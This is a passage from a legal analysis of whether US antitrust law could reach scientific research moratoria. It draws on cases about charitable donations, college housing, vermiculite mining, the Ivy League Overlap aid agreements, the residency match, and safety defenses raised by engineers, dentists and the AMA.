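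The broadest of these rulings concerns charitable donations. Dedication and Everlasting Love to Animals (DELTA), an animal shelter in Los Angeles County, accused the Humane Society of the United States of turning service providers against it and trying to get California's attorney general to discipline it. DELTA claimed to have lost more than $100 million in donations and sought triple that amount. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *Dedication and Everlasting Love to Animals v. Humane Society* (1995). Judge Noonan wrote that asking for donations is not trade or commerce, so there was no market for either charity to dominate. He argued that if all self-serving activity were commercial, the Sherman Act would cover church fairs and even marriages.

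Norgard (1999), in *How Charitable Is the Sherman Act?*, objects that charities use sophisticated business methods to compete for a limited pool of money, and that a blanket rule for fundraising gives unscrupulous organizations a loophole. She found no other federal court that had explicitly adopted the rule by then. The rule would still matter to scientists at Stanford and UCSF, which are in the Ninth Circuit. A laboratory there would have difficulty bringing an antitrust claim over foundation gifts it lost because of a research pause.

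### Student housing and college sports

Colleges also provide services that ordinary businesses sell. In March 1995 Hamilton College announced that it would require all students to live in college housing and buy college meal plans. It already took in more than $7 million a year from room and board, and fraternities and other landlords stood to lose about $1 million. Four fraternities sued under Section 2 of the act, which forbids monopolization and uses the same phrase, "trade or commerce". The college said that fraternity men dominated social life, which put off talented women applicants, but the fraternities said the college wanted the revenue from room and board.

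The trial judge dismissed the fraternities' suit because she regarded the college's policy as an academic decision, much like an admissions standard. The Second Circuit reversed in *Hamilton Chapter of Alpha Delta Phi, Inc. v. Hamilton College* (1997), holding that she should have accepted the fraternities' account of the college's purpose at that early stage. It did not hold that student housing is commerce, and it expressed no view on who should win.

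The appeals judges described a spectrum of university conduct, from setting the curriculum, which is "distinctly noncommercial", to activities such as selling television rights to football games. They rejected the fraternities' argument that anything a college does to improve its reputation is commercial. This helps scientists considerably, because universities do research partly to improve their reputation, and the opposite ruling would have brought much academic research within the act.

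A plaintiff could still use *Hamilton College* to get past a motion to dismiss by alleging that a supposedly scientific pause had a commercial purpose. Against the signers of the Berg letter, an obvious fact to allege would be Stanford's interest in a patent. But in that case the Second Circuit applied a lenient standard for complaints that the Supreme Court later abandoned in *Twombly*, so a plaintiff today would need to allege more supporting facts.

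An activity can also come to be classified as commercial once money enters it. The rules on who may play college sports resemble admissions criteria, and in 1975 a federal court in Massachusetts thought the NCAA's ban on paid athletes probably had nothing to do with commerce. By 2025 colleges could pay athletes. That November the Third Circuit called one of the NCAA's eligibility rules "commercial", according to Law360's *Jett Elad v. NCAA* (2025), though the court also told the player to go back and define the market for his labor.

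The Fourth Circuit took up the same question in April 2026. It rejected the NCAA's argument that its eligibility rules were not commercial, joining the two appeals courts that had already considered the point (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). However, A&O Shearman's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Injunction in Robinson v. NCAA* (2026) explains that the court canceled an order letting the players compete because the trial judge had made legal errors in assessing their chances of success.

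Research fields can change just as quickly. Recombinant DNA had no practical application in July 1974, but by April 1976 Genentech had been founded to commercialize it. A pause that was outside commerce when it began might later fall within it.

### A charity and a halt to mining

The closest precedent for a nonprofit that supports a halt in production concerns vermiculite, a fireproof mineral used in drywall and soil mixes. W.R. Grace was the world's second-largest producer, and Virginia Vermiculite was the third-largest. Grace held most of the mining rights in Louisa County, Virginia, but had never mined there. Virginia Vermiculite had a mine in the county and was using up its reserves.

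The background appears in *Virginia Vermiculite, Ltd. v. WR Grace & Co.-Conn* (2000), a later opinion by the federal trial court. Historic Green Springs, a nonprofit that works to preserve a landmark district in the county, had campaigned against vermiculite mining for about twenty years. In 1991 Grace discussed selling its Virginia reserves to a competitor, Virginia Vermiculite. Virginia Vermiculite never offered more than $1.75 million, though it was willing to pay up to $2.2 million, a price Grace would have accepted. The next year Rae Ely, a director of Historic Green Springs, went to Grace's shareholder meeting and urged an executive to give up any plan to mine in the county. Grace compared the costs of keeping the land, selling it to Virginia Vermiculite and giving it away, and decided to give it to Historic Green Springs.

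Grace made the first gifts in November and December 1992, under deeds with covenants that barred mining forever and bound all later owners. It also transferred two leases, under which the charity agreed not to mine and to make reasonable efforts to prevent mining. A further gift in January 1994 had no written covenant, but Virginia Vermiculite alleged an unwritten understanding. Altogether the charity received almost 1,400 acres with over 40 percent of the known vermiculite deposits in the United States. In May 1994 Grace and the charity rewrote the covenants on two of the properties to bar only vermiculite mining, a change that is hard to explain as a way to protect a historic landscape.

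Virginia Vermiculite sued in February 1995, claiming that the purpose of the gifts was to keep it away from the deposits. The trial court dismissed the charity from the case because it was a nonprofit with noncommercial, sociopolitical aims. Judge Luttig reversed that decision in the Fourth Circuit's *Virginia Vermiculite, Limited v. W.R. Grace & Company* (1998). He wrote that a court must ask whether the transaction is commercial, and that the nature of the organization does not settle the matter. He read *Marjorie Webster* and the Humane Society case as applying the words "trade or commerce", not as creating an exemption for nonprofits.

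Luttig called the land transfer commercial because it reduced the supply of vermiculite, which raised the price, and because it brought the charity a substantial financial gain in the form of land. The charity's managers and members also allegedly had commercial interests that mining might affect.

The charity could be liable without sharing Grace's alleged wish to hurt a competitor, as long as it went along with the restraint knowing that it would harm competition. Luttig added that an exempt organization loses its exemption if it conspires with a non-exempt party. He also refused to treat the transfer as a political boycott, partly because the charity allegedly had a financial interest in it.

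This decision is compatible with *Marjorie Webster* on motive, because a commercial purpose can bring an academic activity within the act even though a charitable purpose cannot exempt a commercial transaction from it. Scientists who agree to withhold something they sell would therefore not help their case at this stage by proving that they acted for safety.

The 1998 ruling was preliminary and only revived the claims. Norgard, who prefers it to the Humane Society decision, incorrectly writes that the court found a violation of the act. After the parties produced evidence, the trial court found that the price of mining rights in the county had not risen at all, which undercut the ruling's premise about prices.

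### Why the charity won in 2002

After the case went back, the trial court thought there was enough evidence of joint action but ruled for Grace and the charity on the Section 1 claim because Virginia Vermiculite had not established a relevant market. Grace then settled, and the charity won the remaining claims at trial. Virginia Vermiculite appealed against the charity.

In *Virginia Vermiculite, Limited v. The Historic Green Springs, Incorporated* (2002), again in an opinion by Luttig, the Fourth Circuit this time ruled for the charity because there had been no joint action. Section 1 requires the parties to "join their resources, rights, or economic power together" to reach a result that their competing interests would otherwise prevent. A genuine gift is a decision by the giver alone. Grace owned the land and had the power to attach the covenants, and Virginia Vermiculite had no evidence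 that the charity had contributed anything in return. The court did not withdraw what it had said about commerce or consider whether the restraint was reasonable.

Olivia Choe (2003), in *A Missed Opportunity*, argues that the charity contributed a good deal. It took over future taxes and lease payments of about $1.1 million, ended its campaign against Grace and suggested restrictions for the covenants. She also points to the trial court's finding that the charity intended to mine the land itself and pass the proceeds to Grace. In her view, the judges focused on the word "gift" because they did not want to hold a nonprofit liable after its commercial partner had settled. She would have ruled for the charity on the ground that competition had not suffered. Virginia Vermiculite's annual sales in North America grew from about 57,000 tons in 1991 to about 80,000 in 1998.

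Choe's argument is stronger, and in any case the gift theory would rarely help scientists, because the signers of a research pause receive nothing from a donor. Each controls a laboratory and gives up work they would otherwise do to compete, which comes close to the 2002 definition of joint action. Their lawyers could reply that the court was thinking of choices that maximize profit, while academic scientists compete mostly to be first to a discovery.

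A better research parallel to Grace's gift would be a company giving a foundation a patent on condition that nobody ever use it to edit embryos. Under the 2002 ruling, the foundation would be safe if it merely accepted the patent, but less safe if it had offered something in return for the restriction, such as ending a campaign against the company.

### A working test for research

None of these cases involved a halt in research, so a test for research has to rest on analogy. It should start with what the participants would have done without the pause and who would have paid them for it. If the pause keeps people from selling goods, services or rights, it restrains commerce, even if they work for charities and have excellent reasons. If it stops only work that nobody sells, it is probably outside the act, unless its organizers were seeking a commercial advantage. Incidental losses to other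 businesses should not change that. The answer may differ among participants in the same pause, because one laboratory may run an experiment for a thesis while another runs it to develop a product.

A pause on basic university research is the least likely to count as a restraint of trade or commerce. A team that studies how a gene works and publishes the result sells nothing, and deciding which experiments scientists should do seems similar to deciding what a college should teach. The 1974 pause and the 2012 bird flu pause mostly covered this kind of research.

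A plaintiff might answer that grants pay for such research. Under the Humane Society ruling, private donations are not commerce. A government grant is harder to classify because the agency pays for a specified project, but the results usually go to the public rather than to the agency as a customer. The defense is weaker when a grant closely resembles a contract for services.

Suppliers could also lose sales during a pause, but *Marjorie Webster* suggests that an incidental restraint is not enough for antitrust law to apply. An enzyme maker might cite the 1998 *Virginia Vermiculite* decision, in which the effect on the market was the first sign of a commercial transaction. In that case, however, Grace's land contained vermiculite, and the alleged purpose of the deal was to keep it off the market. A drop in enzyme orders would be a side effect of stopping an experiment.

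**Patentable research** is a less certain case. An agreement by universities not to license a technique would restrain commerce, because a patent license is a sale of rights. An agreement not to do research that might lead to a patent is less directly connected to commerce. Almost any laboratory discovery might lead to a patent, and if that possibility were enough, the act would cover nearly all academic science.

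The vermiculite litigation gives a plaintiff some support, because the 1998 court called the transfer commercial even though Grace had never mined the land. But vermiculite already had buyers, and people knew roughly where the deposits were. According to Choe, the trial court found that the market for mining rights had no significance independent of the market for the mineral. A claim based on rights to a technique with no product has a similar weakness. The 1974 pause did not stop Stanford from filing its patent application or offering licenses, and the patent's later income makes the field look more commercial in hindsight than a court would have found it then.

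A plaintiff has a much easier case when the research is sponsored. If a drug company pays a university to test a compound, the university is selling a service, and *Goldfarb* applies almost directly, even if the scientist earns nothing extra and the university spends the money on teaching. Universities that agreed to refuse all contracts for one kind of experiment would be restraining commerce even if each continued to do the same work with its own funds. The customer can also be a government, as it was in the case of the Washington trial lawyers.

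Academics face an additional risk when a pause includes corporate partners. Under the 1998 ruling, a charity that knowingly joins a company's restraint cannot rely on its own good intentions. University scientists who helped competing companies agree to abandon a product might therefore have to defend the companies' agreement as well as their own statement.

**Product development** is ordinary commerce. The 13 companies that signed the 2019 statement on gene editing develop treatments in order to sell them, so they could hardly argue that the ethical subject of their commitments puts those commitments outside the act. None of the companies is known to have planned a germline product. That is a good answer to a claim that they harmed competition, but it does not make their business noncommercial. A start-up such as Preventive would be complaining about a future product market, which is harder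 to define than one with current sales.

The 2025 call might encourage suppliers to boycott a laboratory. Such a boycott would restrain commerce even if the laboratory did only basic research, because the affected transaction is the sale of supplies.

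## United States v. Brown University and the suits against nonprofits that followed

The leading antitrust case against universities was about student aid, not research. Starting in 1958, MIT and the eight Ivy League universities agreed on how much to charge the families of students admitted to more than one of them. The universities defended this process, which they called Overlap, as a way to reserve limited aid money for students who needed it, but the Justice Department called it price fixing.

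### How Overlap worked

Louis Bechtle, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Philadelphia, described the arrangement in detail in *United States v. Brown University* (Bechtle, 1992). It had three parts:

1. **Aid for need only.** No member would offer merit scholarships, which reward talent regardless of family income.
2. **A shared formula.** Each winter the members agreed on how to calculate the family contribution, the amount that a student and the student's parents should pay toward a year's costs. Their formula differed from the one Congress had set for federal aid. It counted the income of a divorced parent who did not have custody, for example.
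3. **A shared result.** Each spring, aid officers met for two days to compare their figures for every student admitted to more than one member college. They let differences of less than $500 stand. For larger gaps they agreed on a common figure, often near the middle.

Suppose that MIT and Harvard both admit a student, and that each college charges $25,000 a year, roughly MIT's figure at the time. Each expects her to cover $6,100 with loans and a campus job, MIT's standard amount for 1991–92. MIT calculates that her family can pay $2,000 and Harvard calculates $6,000, the two family contributions the government's economist used in an example at trial. At the spring meeting, the colleges agree on $4,000.

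| Hypothetical student | MIT | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Family contribution before the meeting | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Grant before the meeting | $16,900 | $12,900 |
| Family contribution after the meeting | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Grant after the meeting | $14,900 | $14,900 |

The family can no longer save money by choosing MIT, and the cheapest offer it has is now $2,000 higher. But if the student would have chosen Harvard anyway, she pays $2,000 less because of the meeting.

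MIT said that the aid officers pooled their expertise to get each figure right. Bechtle did not believe this, because the officers spent no more than a few minutes on each disputed case. He found that the figures came more from compromise and expediency than from expertise.

The government easily proved an agreement. The Ivy League presidents' manual gave its purpose as "to neutralize the effect of financial aid" on students' choices. Members also enforced the agreement. In 1986 Princeton began to award $1,000 research grants to excellent students regardless of need, but dropped them after the other members complained. The group tried to recruit Stanford, its only serious outside competitor, but Stanford refused because it believed Overlap violated antitrust law.

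Overlap's founders had better reason to feel safe. In *Ivy League Price-Fixing*, Austin (2006) imagines a 1958 letter in which a lawyer could have told them that the risk was almost nonexistent, because courts then defined trade to exclude the liberal arts and the learned professions. *Goldfarb* removed much of the basis for that advice in 1975, but Overlap continued for another 15 years. An organization that adopts a standing research moratorium on a lawyer's advice should have that advice reviewed periodically.

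### The complaint and the consent decree

The Justice Department sued the nine universities on May 22, 1991, after a two-year investigation. The universities had already stopped the annual meetings. The eight Ivy League universities settled without admitting anything, and only MIT went to trial.

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Final Judgment* (1991) barred the eight schools from agreeing with any other college on aid awards, a formula for calculating need, or whether to offer merit aid. It also barred them from exchanging their plans for future fees or general faculty salaries. Each school had to appoint an antitrust compliance officer and certify its compliance every year for ten years.

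The exceptions are more useful to scientists than the prohibitions. Each university could still adopt a need-based aid policy by itself and publish it, and the universities could jointly lobby for legislation under the *Noerr* doctrine. Laboratories that want to discourage an experiment have much the same lawful options.

In the decree, the government also allowed members of an athletic league to agree on the principle that athletes would get aid only for need, as long as each college used its own measure of need.

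### The 1992 ruling against MIT

MIT first argued that financial aid was charity and so fell outside the Sherman Act. Judge Bechtle called this "pure sophistry". He reasoned that aid is a discount on the price of an education, so colleges that agree on a family's contribution are setting what the family pays.

Bechtle had no doubt that Overlap was price fixing, which is normally illegal per se. But he used the rule of reason as a precaution, because the Supreme Court had repeatedly warned against automatically condemning professional associations. MIT had also argued that courts had too little experience with arrangements like Overlap to apply the per se rule. Bechtle rejected this because courts had plenty of experience with price fixing, whatever the industry. A court could reject the same argument from defenders of a novel research moratorium.

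Bechtle then applied a quick-look analysis. He decided that an agreement to eliminate price competition needed no elaborate study of the market, and he placed a heavy burden of justification on MIT.

MIT's main defense was that competition would destroy a policy that served the public. MIT admitted students without regard to their ability to pay (need-blind admission) and met the full financial need of everyone it admitted. It argued that professors and alumni wanted the best students, so if one college began to attract them with merit scholarships, the others would have to respond, and the money would come out of aid for poorer applicants.

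Bechtle answered with the rule from *Professional Engineers* that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. He also saw no evidence for MIT's prediction. Every college was free to stay need-blind on its own, and if the members gave up the policy as soon as Overlap ended, he would conclude that their commitment had been "less than sincere".

The second answer is a little unfair, because MIT was describing colleges that might sincerely prefer restraint but be unable to maintain it alone. Scientists face the same difficulty, as Paul Berg's group did when it held back alone. Still, Bechtle was entitled to ask for evidence. MIT has remained need-blind since Overlap ended, but this is not a clean test of its prediction because Congress soon let colleges keep part of the arrangement.

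### What the appeals court decided in 1993

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, reversed the ruling on September 17, 1993. All three judges voted to reverse, although the Harvard Crimson (1993) called the decision 2–1. Robert Cowen and Carol Los Mansmann sent the case back for a fuller trial, while Joseph Weis would have ended it in MIT's favor.

The majority opinion, the Third Circuit's *U.S. v. Brown University in Providence in State of R.I* (1993), contains four separate rulings.

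The majority agreed with Bechtle that tuition and aid are commerce. According to MIT News' *Vest Hopes for Fresh Look at Antitrust Aid Case*, the majority called student aid "part and parcel of the process of setting tuition". MIT's nonprofit status and social aims did not change that, although they could affect whether the conduct was lawful.

The judges did not apply the per se rule to Overlap. They accepted that it looked like price fixing, but the educational setting and MIT's claim that it was not trying to increase its revenue made them less certain that the agreement harmed competition. Even without a detailed market study, they still required MIT to justify the agreement.

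**The trial court must consider social-welfare justifications.** The majority held that Bechtle had cut the inquiry short. MIT said that Overlap had let students attend the colleges who otherwise could not have, and had improved education by making classes more diverse. The majority thought these might count as benefits to consumers as well as to society. It wrote that Overlap "may in fact merely regulate competition in order to enhance it".

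Good effects alone would not justify Overlap. The trial court also had to decide whether Overlap advanced its goals and, if it did, whether the colleges had a less restrictive alternative, one that would have achieved comparable benefits while restricting competition substantially less.

The majority gave MIT a chance to prove its case without finding Overlap lawful, and the parties then settled, so MIT never had to. Scientists would most want to cite the third ruling, but they should do so with caution because the judges kept linking social welfare to what students received as customers. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court also later refused to relax antitrust law for social aims unrelated to competition.

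### Judge Weis's dissent

Weis argued in *United States v. Brown University* that the government first had to show that student aid was trade or commerce. He thought it had failed to do so, and that the court therefore should not have considered price fixing, discounts or justification.

Weis borrowed an example from a leading antitrust treatise. Two philanthropists agree that one will care for homeless people on the east side of town and the other for those on the west side. Between businesses this would be an illegal division of the market, but here nobody is selling anything. Weis added that the philanthropists might also agree to distribute food by a formula based on income and family size. He thought that would still be charity, even if the two were otherwise business rivals.

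Weis next objected to calling the aid a "discount". A business gives discounts to sell more or earn more. MIT had over three times as many applicants as places and could have filled its classes with students who paid in full, so it had no commercial reason to cut its price. It spent more than $20 million a year on aid that it could have used for salaries, buildings or laboratories. Weis therefore wanted to treat setting tuition and awarding aid as two different activities. The government had not shown that the colleges conspired over tuition.

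Weis took a test from tax law for telling a gift from a sale. The Singer company had sold sewing machines cheaply to schools and charities. A court held that the school discounts were not gifts, because Singer expected girls who learned on its machines to buy them later. It held that the discounts to charities mostly were gifts, even though they also improved Singer's image. Weis considered MIT's aid a gift, like the discounts to charities. The government argued that better students would raise MIT's reputation, but he found this speculative and thought that prestige was in any case different from money.

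He also disputed that Overlap had made the offers identical. Colleges agreed on the family contribution but still chose how to fill the remaining need, so one might offer a grant and another a bank loan. Finally, he warned that private suits for treble damages would take money away from student aid. One such suit was already under way against Wesleyan University, which belonged to a related group of colleges. A judge had refused to dismiss it in 1991, though the plaintiff later failed to have it certified as a class action.

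This argument's weak point is that the aid was available only to students who enrolled at the college that offered it. MIT charged those students whatever the grant did not cover, whereas a charity that feeds homeless people doesn't charge them for part of the meal. The U.S. Department of Justice has since argued that a college may have an economic reason to cut prices for excellent students even when it has full-paying applicants, because excellent students improve the education it can offer everyone else.

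Weis's reasoning applies much better to foundations that agree not to fund an experiment, since they sell nothing to the laboratories they turn down. The majority opinion doesn't conflict with this, because it relies on the link between aid and tuition.

### Whether families paid more

Economists disagreed about whether Overlap cost families money. At trial, the government's expert compared the nine colleges with several others he considered similar and found that the nine generally took in more per student, after aid. MIT's expert used data on more than 220 institutions, adjusted for other influences on price, and found no effect. Bechtle set both studies aside because he thought the loss of competition was sufficient harm by itself.

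A later paper, *Antitrust and Higher Education*, concluded that the agreement had no effect on the average tuition paid. Its lead author, Dennis Carlton, had been MIT's expert witness, which is a reason to read the finding with some care but not to dismiss it.

The hypothetical student shows how an unchanged average can hide losses. Her two family contributions average $4,000 both before and after the meeting, but her cheapest offer rises by $2,000. The government's economist looked for this effect in MIT's 1988 records. Among students whose figures the colleges had changed in two-way comparisons, the cheapest offer rose by $1,091 on average. Bechtle noted that much of MIT's criticism of the government's data was sound, so the exact amount is doubtful. Still, the findings are compatible, because Overlap may have left the colleges no richer while taking bargaining power from particular families.

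The experts also differed over whether nonprofits have any reason to collude. MIT argued that colleges pursue many goals, so economists cannot assume that their cooperation hurts consumers. The government's expert replied that a college can spend extra revenue on itself, through higher salaries, better buildings or more travel. This argument applies less to a research moratorium, because scientists who give up an experiment usually collect no extra revenue.

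### The settlement and Section 568

The Justice Department dropped its case against MIT in December 1993, three months after the appeal. Under the settlement, MIT could agree with other colleges to base aid only on need and to measure need by common principles, if the colleges admitted students need-blind and met their full need. It could not discuss what an individual student would receive. The settlement was separate from the consent decree and allowed a good deal of what the decree prohibited. Austin is mistaken in writing that MIT joined the decree that year.

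In 1992, soon after the trial, Congress passed a measure that let colleges agree to award their own aid only on the basis of need and to adopt shared principles for judging need. Colleges could not discuss the aid they planned to offer any particular applicant they had in common. The measure ran for two years and did not affect pending cases. MIT News reported that Bechtle's order against MIT nevertheless made an exception for the conduct Congress had just authorized.

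Section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act replaced the earlier antitrust exemption in 1994. It covered only colleges that admitted all their students need-blind. These colleges could agree to give only need-based aid, to use common principles of need analysis and a common application form, and to exchange applicants' financial data through a third party. According to Dhadi (2025), one aim was to prevent bidding wars for top students, and MIT had made essentially the same argument at trial. Congress extended the exemption several times but let it lapse on September 30, 2022.

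These measures removed the part of Overlap that most resembled price fixing, the bargaining over individual families, and kept much of the rest. A research moratorium could be designed similarly, with scientists agreeing on how to assess a hazard and each laboratory deciding about its own experiments. But the colleges relied on a statute that protected them from antitrust liability, and no similar statute covers such an agreement among scientists.

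### The class action against the 568 Group

The 568 Presidents Group, a group of wealthy private universities named after the section of the law, used the exemption to run a joint system for measuring financial need. In January 2022, former students sued 16 of the universities in federal court in Chicago, and later added Johns Hopkins. The students alleged that the system had inflated what they paid after aid.

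Section 568 should have been a complete defense, but the students argued that several members were not need-blind and that some favored the children of wealthy donors. Columbia openly stated that admission to its School of General Studies was not need-blind, according to The New York Times (2022). *Top universities face losing billions as legal case gains* (2022) explains that the law required every participating institution to be need-blind.

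The Justice Department (2022) supported the students on this point in a court filing that July. It argued that judges should read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and that a university could lose its exemption without actually knowing that another member had broken the rule. If that is right, one participant's violation can expose even those that followed the rule to antitrust liability. A future exemption for research moratoria would carry the same risk if it depended on every participant's conduct.

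Twelve of the 17 universities have settled, for a total of about $320 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Vanderbilt paid the most, $55 million. The other five, Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania, chose to keep fighting the case. The students' expert estimated their losses at $685 million, or more than $2 billion if trebled. In January 2026 the court allowed the claims to go forward, according to the law firm LCW's *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities’ Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward* (2026). No verdict has been reported since.

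These sums are a better guide to the financial risk than the original Brown case, in which the government asked for no damages. They also depend on a large class of people who paid a known price, which a plaintiff would struggle to find in most research moratoria.

Bloomberg Law's *Higher Ed Sector Must Adapt as Antitrust Scrutiny Intensifies* (2025) describes two other recent suits. In *House v. NCAA*, college athletes challenged limits on their pay, and the NCAA and the largest conferences agreed to settle for about $2.8 billion. In *Hansen v. Northwestern*, students challenged the practice, which Overlap had also followed, of counting a noncustodial parent's assets. A judge dismissed the *Hansen* complaint in September 2025 because it did not plausibly allege an agreement among the universities. The Overlap colleges had put their agreement in writing, so they could not have used that defense.

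### The medical residency match

*Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges* concerned the national match through which most new doctors in the United States get jobs training as residents in teaching hospitals. Applicants and hospitals rank each other, a computer pairs them, and both sides promise beforehand to accept the result. An applicant therefore can't collect several offers and ask one hospital to beat another's salary.

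In 2002 Paul Jung and two other doctors sued the Association of American Medical Colleges, the organization that runs the residency match, and several hospitals and medical schools. They claimed that the match and the exchange of salary information together kept residents' pay low. In February 2004 a federal judge in Washington dismissed some defendants but let the central claim continue. He cited *Brown* as a case in which an agreement between universities was commercial enough for antitrust law to apply.

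Two months later, Congress ended the case with a section of the Pension Funding Equity Act of 2004. The section declared that running or taking part in a residency match does not violate antitrust law, and that nobody may use the match as evidence in an antitrust suit. It is still illegal for hospitals to agree directly with each other on what to pay residents. Unlike the 1992 measure on student aid, the section applied to cases already in court. The judge dismissed the remaining claims that August, and an appeals court affirmed in 2006.

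The defenders of the match had a good argument that it spared students and hospitals a chaotic rush of early offers, but they won by persuading Congress and never had to prove that argument at trial. Teaching hospitals and medical schools could get Congress's attention quickly because they are large employers in every part of the country. A few dozen scientists who had paused an unpopular experiment might not be able to do the same.

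### A pause that sets no price

*Brown* shows that the Justice Department is willing to sue respected nonprofits over conduct they consider charitable, and that eight out of nine may settle before trial. It also makes it harder for universities to defend an agreement by citing their charters or motives. But the majority's ruling on commerce depends on tuition, and an agreement to stop an experiment does not set a fee or reduce a discount. Someone who sued over the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research could not point to any equivalent of a family comparing two schools' financial aid offers.

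The part of Overlap most like a research moratorium is the ban on merit scholarships, in which the colleges gave up a whole way of competing rather than agreeing on an amount. Laboratories that stop a line of research also give up a way to compete for grants, staff and discoveries. A plaintiff might cite Bechtle, who condemned the ban separately from the meetings about individual students. But he condemned it because merit scholarships were price cuts on something the colleges sold. The transaction is what matters, as in *Virginia Vermiculite*, so the comparison is convincing only if the laboratories sell the research in question.

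The lack of a price also affects the burden of proof. MIT had to justify Overlap at the outset because agreements of that type nearly always suppress competition, and the appeals court left this burden in place. A court would have much less reason to presume that a pause in basic research causes harm, so the plaintiff would probably have to prove harm first. Most rule-of-reason cases fail at that step. A pause on products that rival companies were about to sell would be different, because it would cut output.

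If the court reached the question of less restrictive alternatives, it would look closely at the terms of the pause. The 1974 letter would do fairly well, because it was narrow and proposed an early meeting to reconsider. A plaintiff could still argue that containment rules would have given enough protection from the beginning, since the scientists adopted such rules at Asilomar. The signers could reply that nobody had yet worked out the rules. An indefinite ban on a whole field, with no procedure for lifting it, would be much harder to defend.

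*Brown* would give scientists limited assurance even if their moratorium fit the decision perfectly. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Most signers of the 1974 letter worked in California, Massachusetts or New York, where judges may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

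## Deciding whether safety or scientific judgment can justify the pause

If a court finds that a research pause is an agreement that restrains commerce, and that no protection for petitioning the government or for labor activity covers it, the scientists will want to argue that the research was dangerous. They could make that argument under the rule of reason but not under the per se rule. Even under the rule of reason, the Supreme Court has repeatedly insisted that a justification must concern competition, and a danger to the public usually doesn't.

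### The engineers' safety defense

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked on bridges, factories and other structures. Under its 1964 code of ethics, clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The federal government sued the society in 1972.

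The society argued that bidding was dangerous because good design takes time, and an engineer who won a job with a very low price would be tempted to do inferior work that could hurt people. The trial court made no finding on this claim. The U.S. Supreme Court held that none was needed, because under the rule of reason courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Justice Stevens called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." He thought it helped the government, since the society's ban on bidding could prevent bad work only by keeping prices up.

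Stevens accepted that bidding might sometimes lead to defective work. A client who cared most about safety could ignore price, and an engineer could refuse to quote a fee before understanding the job. But engineers could not agree to make that choice for every client. The society pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the same way. Stevens answered that one buyer's decision not to seek lower prices does not entitle sellers to impose it on other buyers. Scientists who defended a pause by saying that NIH had refused to fund the work could expect a similar answer, that a funder's right to refuse by itself doesn't authorize laboratories to agree to turn down everyone else's money.

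Stevens also declined to make an exception for hazardous goods and services, which is the most worrying part of the opinion for the organizers of a research pause. Because so many things can cause serious harm, from cars to medicines, he thought such an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

The decision leaves some room for restrictions. A footnote mentions that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is marketed when the limits did not harm competition and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. The society could also ask the trial court to allow a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, wanted to leave open whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a professional rule. He voted against the engineers because their rule was "grossly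 overbroad", applying even when a client had given several engineers complete information about the project.

A scientific society that lost a suit over a pause might have to stop stating officially that the experiment was unethical. The injunction against the engineers' society barred it from publishing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. The majority held that the First Amendment allowed this, but Chief Justice Burger dissented on that point.

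### Dentists and college sports

The Court applied the same reasoning to health care in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Indiana dentists had agreed to withhold patients' x-rays from insurers, which wanted them for cost control. Pertschuk (1983), writing for the FTC, acknowledged that dentistry differs from selling salt or tobacco but concluded that it is still a business. The dentists said they were protecting patients, because an insurer might refuse to pay for necessary treatment based on an x-ray alone. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order. It saw the dentists' defense as the same argument the engineers had made, that customers would choose badly if they got the information they wanted. It added that the evidence did not show that careful use of x-rays led to worse care.

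The dentists' case also confirmed that direct proof of harm can replace proof of market power. This would help someone suing over a pause that had visibly taken a product off the market.

The Court cited the engineers' case again in *Alston*, when it refused to relax the law for the NCAA's social aims and told the NCAA to take that request to Congress. But the trial court left in place the NCAA's limits on pay unrelated to education, because they helped keep college sports distinct from professional sports and so gave fans a wider choice. Scientists would likewise have to present their social aim as a benefit to competition, perhaps by showing that a short pause allowed laboratories to develop a safety test that buyers could later use to compare products.

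### The patient-care defense in *Wilk*

The most helpful precedent for professional judgment is the chiropractors' suit against the American Medical Association (AMA), even though the AMA eventually lost. In 1963 the AMA set up a Committee on Quackery, whose stated mission was to contain and ultimately eliminate chiropractic. In 1966 the AMA labeled chiropractic an "unscientific cult", which brought chiropractors under its ethical rule against associating with unscientific practitioners. The hospital accrediting body warned that a hospital would very probably lose its accreditation if it let chiropractors use its facilities.

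In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, five chiropractors sued medical organizations over a boycott, and a jury found for the organizations. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered a new trial. Doyle (1983) distinguished three motives the doctors might have had: making money, protecting the public in general, and caring properly for their own patients. Only the third could excuse the boycott, because Doyle thought antitrust law could consider a doctor's wish to practice scientific medicine. He relied partly on Blackmun's opinion in the engineers' case.

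The patient-care defense demands a lot of proof. Once the plaintiffs have shown that the rule restricted competition, the defendants must prove four things:

1. They were genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of each of their patients.
2. That concern was objectively reasonable.
3. It was their dominant motive.
4. They could not have adequately met the concern in a way that restricted competition less.

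At the second trial the AMA proved its sincerity and its dominant motive but failed on the other two points. The judge acknowledged that plenty of material supported the belief that all chiropractic was unscientific. But the committee also had evidence that chiropractors treated some problems, such as back injuries, better than doctors did, and its members were not open-minded about it. The concern stopped being reasonable at some point during the boycott, which lasted until 1980. The AMA also offered no evidence that it had considered a milder approach, such as educating the public.

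The AMA also tried to turn its concern into an argument about competition. Its economist testified that the boycott informed patients, who cannot easily judge medical care, about the difference between doctors and chiropractors. The trial judge called this speculative because the economist had neither conducted nor read any study of the effect. Manion (1990), writing for the appeals court, agreed and upheld the injunction. He added that later Supreme Court decisions, including the one about the Indiana dentists, might cast doubt on whether the patient-care defense still exists, but he did not need to decide that question.

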